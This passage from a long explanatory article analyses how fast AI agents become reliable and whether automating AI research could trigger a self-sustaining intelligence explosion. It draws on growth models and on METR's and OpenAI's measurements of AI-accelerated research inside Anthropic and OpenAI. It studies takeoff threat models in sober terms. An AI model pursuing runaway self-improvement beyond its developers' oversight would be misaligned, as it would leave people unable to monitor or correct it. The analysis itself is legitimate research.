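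Karpathy and Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, both point out that remote staff assist the cars when they run into difficulty, even though the drivers' seats are empty. The cars' record therefore measures the software and the staff together. The same is true of the agents that send doubtful patient records to a clinician.

### Whether software can avoid the long wait

Patel objected that AI agents should become dependable faster than self-driving cars did, because another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier" than anything in the physical world. If a repair attempt takes half an hour, a thousand copies of the agent can make 30,000 attempts in 15 hours. Waymo also runs trials in parallel, but it has to build a car for each extra trial, and a failure can injure somebody.

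The delay often comes from reviewing results and fixing problems rather than from running the attempts. If an engineer spends ten minutes reading each of those 30,000 repairs, the reading takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should in theory take about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because systems break, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious results. Some trials are also slow to run. An agent that supervises month-long training runs would need 3,000 of them to support a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability. With 100 running at a time, that would take two and a half years and an enormous amount of computing.

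Running many copies also makes failures appear sooner. In the same interview, Patel suggested a person makes a driving mistake about once every seven years, and asked what would happen if a coding agent had to meet that standard. If a thousand copies worked day and night, and each made one serious mistake per seven years of work, there would be a mistake about every two and a half days. That rate is useful in a test, where the mistakes do no harm, but not in a bank's payment system.

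A second reply is that simulation can produce rare cases on demand. If a simulator makes a 1-in-100,000 event happen once in every 100 trials, engineers will find the resulting fault about a thousand times sooner. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo did this before its freeway launch, using closed courses, simulated roads and synthetic scenarios, and varying the behaviour of its car and of other drivers. Its cars still entered closed lanes. Simulation may well have removed many other faults, but it can reproduce only circumstances that somebody has thought to include or that its generator happens to create.

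Coding has an advantage here because a test can run the real program. For example, a test can force two users to save the same file at once, thousands of times an hour, to look for a crash that occurs only then. Engineers can also feed the program random inputs that no customer has tried. However, a test that makes rare events common doesn't measure how often the agent will fail in ordinary use, so it can't replace the 3,000 or 30,000 representative attempts. Simulating what a customer wants is also much harder than simulating two people saving a file.

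The third reply is that one fix reaches every copy. This is true of both coding agents and Waymo's cars, but sending out a fix was never the slow part. Waymo took about two months to begin returning to freeways, and the problem came back within four. Shared software also spreads failures. On 5 November, three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, where three human drivers might not have.

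Patel also objected that much of the work on self-driving went into giving cars basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already have. He said such a model can understand somebody waving traffic down the road without special training. Putting AI into a new job might then be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city. An agent that understands software could likewise find some faults by reading the code before they cause a failure, as the ELITE system did with its own scaffold. This is probably the best reason to expect the last failures to disappear faster in coding than they did on the road. Karpathy replied that language models still make many mistakes and have many gaps, and that he wasn't sure how much they provide without further work. Waymo's recall over police hand signals a year later involved almost the same situation as Patel's example, but it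 doesn't directly test his claim about general models.

### When the faults keep changing

The analysis so far assumes that no new faults appear. In practice they do, because customers change their software, road crews close new lanes and companies move into new places. If each new kind of failure happens once before engineers remove it, the failure rate eventually settles at the number of new kinds per attempt. An agent that makes 1,000 attempts a week and acquires one new kind of failure each week will fail on about 0.1 per cent of attempts in the long run, however rare each kind is. With 100,000 attempts a week and still one new kind, it will fail on about 0.001 per cent. Heavy use can therefore make a system more dependable, as long as new faults don't increase in proportion to use.

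Moving to a new place can bring many new faults at once. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the only one of four cities in the Insurance Institute's study where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's figures through June 2026 show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin than the human benchmark. The cars may have improved with experience in the city, but the two studies used different measures, and chance may have affected the early result.

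Repairs can add faults too. Suppose engineers remove a fault that spoils 1 attempt in 100,000, and one such repair in 50 introduces a new fault that spoils 1 attempt in 1,000. On average, each repair then adds 1 failure in 50,000 attempts, twice as many as it removes. Adams made a related argument about IBM's customers. Installing a fix for a very rare fault they had not yet encountered could do more harm than good, because the fix might itself be faulty.

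Every change also weakens the evidence from earlier trials. Reimer told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. The rule of three strictly applies to one fixed version, so an agent that rewrites its scaffold every night would never finish a week-long test of 30,000 attempts. Its developer could carry over some of the evidence by showing that each rewrite left most of the system unchanged, or by rerunning a large set of old tests, but neither method would catch a new kind of fault that the old tests don't cover.

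## When each improvement speeds up the next

An agent that often fails can still help a laboratory find better training methods, but that doesn't mean the laboratory will keep getting faster. Economists use growth models to study whether it will. These models serve the same purpose as Bostrom's ratio but use quantities that are measurable in principle.

### A growth model in one line

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing. In the simplest model, the speed of improvement depends only on the level already reached:

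dA/dt = A^ε

The exponent ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when A is one per cent higher. Good algorithms can help researchers find more of them, which raises ε, but researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, which lowers it.

Dividing dA/dt by A gives the growth rate, A^(ε − 1). If ε is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If ε is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If ε is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − ε) times as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year:

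| ε | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

In the last row, all the doublings together take less than 41 months, however many there are. The equation therefore predicts infinite efficiency within that time, a result mathematicians call a finite-time blow-up. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The model is useful if it fits for a while before some limit applies.

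When a fixed number of people do all the research, ε seems to be below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that found this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, as well as in software and AI algorithms. In those industries, steady growth has required more and more research effort.

### Adding AI to the loop

AI adds a second route. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each route and add up the routes. AI progress then accelerates by itself if the total elasticity, E, is above 1:

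E = ε₀ + ε₁ε₂ > 1

- ε₀ is the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on the speed of further progress, as in the one-line model.
- ε₁ is the effect of AI capability on the speed of algorithmic progress.
- ε₂ is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

Suppose ε₀ is 0.4, ε₁ is 0.2 and ε₂ is 2. The total is 0.4 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, so growth slows. If ε₁ rises to 0.4, the total becomes 1.2 and growth accelerates, even without more people or chips.

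The condition depends on how much each further gain in capability adds to research, not on how much of the work AI already does. A laboratory whose models write nearly all its code could still be below the threshold if the next model adds little to its research.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and use two estimates from past data. First, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has the research effort behind it, counting both staff and computing for experiments. Keeping the pace steady has therefore taken about one per cent more research effort for each one per cent improvement in efficiency. Second, one point on the index corresponds to an increase of about 15 per cent in either training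 computing or algorithmic efficiency.

If a laboratory gains one point through better algorithms alone, it needs about 15 per cent more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Progress accelerates if the new model adds more than that and slows if it adds less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would maintain its rate of improvement if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

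The paper's estimate of the actual gain is about 9 per cent a point. When Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not found a clear gain in engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a gain of 9 per cent a point compounds to about fourfold over that range. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

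The true average may be lower than 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and a faster engineer speeds up only part of the research.

But an average can conceal a rising trend. Suppose productivity rose 1.4-fold over the first eight points and reached four times its starting level over the next eight. The gain per point would have been about 4 per cent in the first half and about 14 per cent, close to the threshold, in the second. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

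The threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 2.5-fold, for the initial training of large models, to tenfold, for the whole development process. If research effort still triples each year, the low estimate implies a threshold of about 18 per cent and the high one a threshold of about 7 per cent, which the estimated gain would already exceed. Research effort may also be more than tripling each year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

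Spending provides another check. Older estimates imply that one point on the index is worth as much to a laboratory as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If the laboratory spends its money where it helps most, the effect on all research is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. For the effect to reach 15 per cent, that share would have to be between half and all of the budget. No laboratory publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low.

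In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The comparison of 9 with 15 is therefore weak evidence that the feedback could not yet sustain itself in mid-2026.

### One laboratory or several

A single laboratory may be the wrong unit to study. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a number like the k in Yudkowsky's reactor. The number is the boost that a gain in AI capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research is getting harder. A small gain grows from round to round if the number is above one and fades if it is below one.

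Suppose a gain of 100 units at one laboratory leads to a gain of 70 units there in the next round and 40 at a rival that copies its methods, and the rival's gains have the same effects in reverse. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold, because a gain of 100 leads to only 70. With copying, their combined gain is 110 units in the next round and 121 in the round after that. Sharing improvements can make an industry's progress self-sustaining even when no single company's is, which fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's.

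In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing whether a laboratory is above the threshold for self-amplification. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of self-amplification. Self-amplification can also be too slow at first for anyone to notice, and it can end when the remaining improvements become too hard to find.

### More copies or better ones

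Many growth models treat AI research as a single quantity, so that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students would do better AI research than one of the field's best researchers. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research AI does on those tasks per unit of computing.

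Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. Tasks that still need people slow progress if only efficiency improves, while a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which is roughly the number of times that efficiency or capability doubles when cumulative research doubles. Both returns must be above 1 for the acceleration to continue.

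His best estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated without limit in 49 per cent of his simulations. Whether it did depended mostly on how fast efficiency was improving. It happened in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

This is consistent with the 9 per cent figure, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback has been since coding agents appeared, while Tadepalli asks where past trends would lead as AI takes over more of the research. But his model covers only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing for experiments and training, which could also limit progress.

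### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord shows that if every round takes the same time, capability cannot become infinite in finite time, however large each gain is. Only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

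For example, suppose a system starts at level 10 and squares its level every month. It reaches 100 after one month, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After a year, its level is a 1 followed by 4,096 zeros, which is enormous but still finite.

Shorter rounds make the difference. If the first round takes one month and each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the total time in months is:

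1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

Infinitely many rounds fit into ten months, so capability passes every finite level in that time even if each round adds only the same amount. This requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough. If the first takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month and so on, the total time grows without limit, and capability remains finite at any given time.

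Physical limits prevent the infinite version. In the ten-month example, the hundredth round would last about 78 seconds. The AI would have to design, train and test its successor in that time, but many steps of a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and signals take time to cross a chip. Ord notes that some loops are already very short, since an agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds. But improving a model's initial training takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. If an agent keeps rewriting its scaffold while everything else stays the same, it will probably run out of useful changes.

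Suppose no round can take less than a day and each one makes the system 10 per cent better. The laboratory reaches that minimum after about 33 rounds, in the tenth month. From then on, growth is exponential again but far faster than at the start, with the system doubling about once a week until it meets some other limit. Ord thinks this sequence of slow exponential growth, a burst of acceleration and then fast exponential growth is quite plausible.

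Burtsev derives a similar limit in a different way. If each round of improvement multiplies a gain by 1.5 and takes six months, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. Adding researchers and chips cannot raise that limit unless it shortens the rounds.

Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether a blow-up is coming. An elasticity above 1 today is some evidence for one, but the outcome also depends on how the elasticity changes and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

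### The case for an explosion on fixed chips

In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all AI research and the stock of chips stayed the same. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would then find still better algorithms.

In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months, and every later doubling happens within eight months of the start. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much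 work as the one before.

Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements that these figures leave out. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because fixed computing power would make progress harder. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30 to 60 per cent.

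Progress could be fast even without an explosion. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes longer, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson guess that AI is improving at very roughly that rate today, counting more chips as well as better software.

Training each new model also takes time. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fit into 20 months. If each takes 75 per cent as long, they fit into eight months. However, a laboratory that uses efficiency gains to shorten its training runs has less of those gains left to make its models more capable.

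### Computing power for experiments

Eth and Davidson's evidence comes from years when researchers' computing power was growing. If the discoveries depended on that growth, progress could stall with a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computing from 2014 to 2024.

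They estimated σ, the percentage by which a company increases its computing per researcher when researchers become one per cent more expensive relative to computing. If σ is above 1, researchers and computing can largely replace each other, so many more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing caps research output, however many researchers there are.

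The two estimates support opposite conclusions. The first counts all research computing equally and gives a σ of 2.58. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its best model, and gives −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one can't be distinguished from zero, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while the best models grew so fast that a full-sized experiment became more expensive.

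Neither estimate is solid. Both rely on only 27 data points, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. That doesn't matter if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. In one of their checks, calculating computing prices differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line.

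Eth and Davidson reply that with more efficient algorithms, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu's second model partly addresses this. In it, better algorithms also make the best AI model more powerful, so an experiment has to be more ambitious to count as nearly full-sized, and the number of such experiments the chips can run stays the same.

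Laboratories can also learn from smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But a fixed thousandfold reduction in the size of experiments would raise the ceiling only once. To keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at learning from small experiments. Eth and Davidson give some reasons to think they could. With abundant labour, a laboratory could check every experiment for faults before running it, stop each one as soon as the result is clear, and analyse the results much more thoroughly. Nobody has measured how much this would help.

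Cunningham and colleagues note that past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, so progress may stall if training runs stop growing. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their computing power was growing. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for other methods.

### Limits to working in parallel

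Even with enough computing power, a laboratory may be unable to use all its AI researchers at once. Standard growth models allow for some duplicated work, but they set no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. For example, if 100 times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, then 10,000 times as many make progress 100 times as fast.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No matter how many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but each one still takes time, and researchers need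 the results of one to plan the next.

Researchers can't run every possible experiment at once either. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion weights, each either 0 or 1, has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. A device that stored them all with today's technology would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

The ceiling can rise as laboratories develop better ways to divide and combine work, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. If these methods improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

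Trammell acknowledges that AI researchers can share knowledge far more easily than people do, so moving from people to machines could raise the ceiling a great deal in one step. He also acknowledges that each AI researcher may become more intelligent, which does not depend on running more of them. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and a fixed time to work on it, to see when additional agents stop helping. The results would show more about the ceiling than further estimates from the era of human research.

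### Running short of data

Some critics expect data to be the tightest limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) quotes Tom Reed, formerly of the AI policy research centre GovAI, who argues that much of what an AI researcher needs to know isn't written down anywhere. This knowledge includes judgement about which experiments are worth running and how to manage huge computing clusters, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Reed thinks collecting it could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

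Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that building them depends heavily on scarce human experts. For example, making an environment that trains models to resist malicious instructions takes people who are good at inventing such instructions.

Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author, replies that AI should need far less data once it finds better ways to learn. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so efficient learning is possible. Automated researchers could look for such methods in programming and mathematics, where they can create their own problems and check the answers. They could then use a small amount of real-world data to test whether the methods work elsewhere. He also expects companies to spend whatever it takes to get the data they need.

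The teenager example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how soon AI researchers would achieve it. It also leaves out everything a teenager has learned about the world before the first driving lesson. Reed doubts that automated researchers will be especially good at inventing new approaches, while Davidson expects them to find one quickly. Transformer describes the dispute as mostly about timing, with estimates ranging from months to 20 years or more.

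### Narrow and broad gains

The data problem is less serious for the feedback loop than for other uses of AI, because the loop needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, and AI can often test those automatically. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms this is a narrow capability, and their condition for accelerating algorithms does not depend on the broad capabilities that affect the wider economy. Algorithmic progress could therefore accelerate while AI's ability to run a hospital or negotiate a contract improved slowly.

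For broad capabilities to accelerate too, gains in algorithms have to keep carrying over to other work. They might not if AI needs on-the-job experience that better algorithms can't supply. Reed (2026) points out in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI companies have narrowed their efforts to coding and AI research, and disputes the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI research is automated. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, but note that it might not stay narrow. For instance, a system used to improve benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from experience while in use, which would help with almost everything.

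The same distinction applies within AI research. By Amdahl's law, if two processes each account for half the compute used in training and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Progress accelerates for a while and then stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Some individual improvements have natural limits too. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can run at most twice as fast.

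### Where reliability comes in

None of these equations includes an agent's success rate at a particular task. Reliability affects their results only if it changes how much research gets done.

Some measures of reliability can misleadingly suggest an explosion. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time averages ten attempts per failure. At 99 per cent it averages 100, and at 99.9 per cent 1,000. If the agent becomes perfect, this number becomes infinite, while the success rate only reaches 100 per cent. Ord uses a similar example to show that a measure can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. He gives the same warning about METR's time horizon, because an agent with an infinite horizon would perform perfectly on the kinds of task that METR tests but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn new things.

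Suppose the kind of fault the repair agent fixes takes up 4 per cent of a laboratory's research effort. If the agent's success rate rises from 10 to 100 per cent, the laboratory can use that effort elsewhere, and research output rises by about 4 per cent at most. The gain happens only once, because a perfect agent has no failures left to remove.

Reliability can matter much more when people have to stay involved because of failures. Suppose researchers spend 20 per cent of their time supervising month-long training runs. An agent that fails half the time saves them no time. Once it is dependable enough to work alone, they can hand the job over, and their output rises by 25 per cent. If a model only one point better on the Epoch index made this possible, the gain would be well above the 15 per cent threshold. But the next point might bring no such gain, and progress would slow again unless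 another job was ready to hand over.

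## What AI companies' own research shows

Only the AI companies can see how much faster their research goes once they hand a job to AI, because the whole process happens inside the companies, including directing the models and checking their work. The companies also decide how much outsiders may see. In November 2026, OpenAI published detailed figures on its own researchers, and METR published the results of a long investigation at Anthropic.

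### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

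METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress mainly with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

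The speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' scores, which would exaggerate the later gains. In that case, 1.4 is probably more accurate. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores less reliable.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level without AI's help. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. New training methods can speed up progress on their own. Epoch AI found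 that three of four public measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because developers had started to train models to reason at length. Models trained this way first appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they don't directly explain the later rise, but another change of method could have a similar effect.

Readers can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on hidden evidence. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D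 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

### One big step or a steeper slope

Much of the rise in Anthropic's scores came with Claude Mythos Preview and later models. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Unreleased models make that reading harder to defend, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

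A one-time jump in scores and a lasting increase in the speed of research lead to different forecasts. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year. If a new, larger family of models adds 14 points once and nothing else changes, that year's gain is 29 points, but the next year's is 15 again. If research has become twice as fast, the next year's gain is about 30. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. On that reading, the acceleration is real but smaller, and part of the year's progress won't recur.

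Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the opposite risk more seriously. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This result depends mostly on the assumption of compounding. METR compared only two periods, and a single doubling of speed fits a one-time step to a faster rate as well as it fits the start of a runaway process. Distinguishing them would require at least a third period. A faster pace also does not by itself show whether each new point on the index adds the 15 per cent to research output that self-sustaining acceleration would need.

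Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

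The same review shows how much a company's omissions can matter. In its public report in August, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher true figure plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

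### OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) addresses more directly how fast partial success becomes dependable. It estimates how often agents complete, without help, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Rates varied widely by kind of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. This variation is a better guide than the overall figure to which jobs a laboratory can hand over.

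Doubling a success rate in seven months is fast. In the S-shaped curve from the training model earlier, a single number θ determines the success rate. If θ keeps rising at the same speed, success on these tasks would reach 90 per cent in early 2028 and 99 per cent in mid-2029. Going from about 50 to 99 per cent would take a little over two and a half years, within the two to three and a half years that the time-horizon curves gave.

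Anthropic's figures suggest a faster rise. The company reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks went from 26 to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. If the odds of success kept growing at that rate, the success rate would reach 99 per cent in about nine more months. But a Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly finished the job without needing correction. Lenient judging could inflate the score, and a change in what engineers ask for could shift it. The calculation also treats an average over many different jobs as if it were the success rate on a single job.

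OpenAI's researchers changed what they asked agents to do. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, an earlier report from September 2026, sorted agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. Monitoring is now one of the things agents do best, so giving them more of it could explain some of the rise in their average performance.

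For example, suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79 per cent of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25 per cent of the time. If monitoring grows from 30 to 50 per cent of the tasks, average success rises from 41 to 52 per cent, although the agents are no better at either task. The bias can also go the other way, because harder requests lower the average, and OpenAI found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer work over time. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person removes some of this effect, but three hours of debugging can still be much harder than three hours of monitoring.

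The September figures have other limits. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome it could not determine. People also helped with many of the successes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

Use of AI has grown faster than its success. In mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and in October the median researcher used $2,400. By August the organisation's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, whereas before June they had run for less time in total than people worked. These figures measure effort, like Sunehag's grind, so they can't show how much the extra agents discovered.

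### Forty-five times the code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The share passed 90 per cent in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much in the third.

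If research progress had grown in proportion to code output, Anthropic would now make as much progress about every eight days as it did in all of 2024. METR estimates that the pace of improvement has about doubled. This comparison slightly understates the agents' contribution, because a laboratory needs more and more research just to keep the same pace. Even so, most of the extra code evidently doesn't lead to faster progress.

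Anthropic says that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code does work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't necessarily bring the next model four years closer. Writing code is also only one part of research, so the other parts limit the overall gain.

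Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless calculated that the eightfold increase implies that coding agents at least double what each researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree. He used standard economic models and assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

Employees' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. Redwood Research considers that very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed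 a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the answers provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

The share of work that AI leads is a more informative measure than lines of code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads most internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. However, the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The work that agents took over between February and August was also presumably the easiest to give them, so they may take over the remaining three-quarters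 more slowly.

### Work held to an employee's standard

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing charts, with staff grading the results by hand. A score of 100 per cent means the work would be acceptable from an employee. In the first round, published in October 2026, the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65 per cent still means a failed task, since somebody has to find and fix every mistake.

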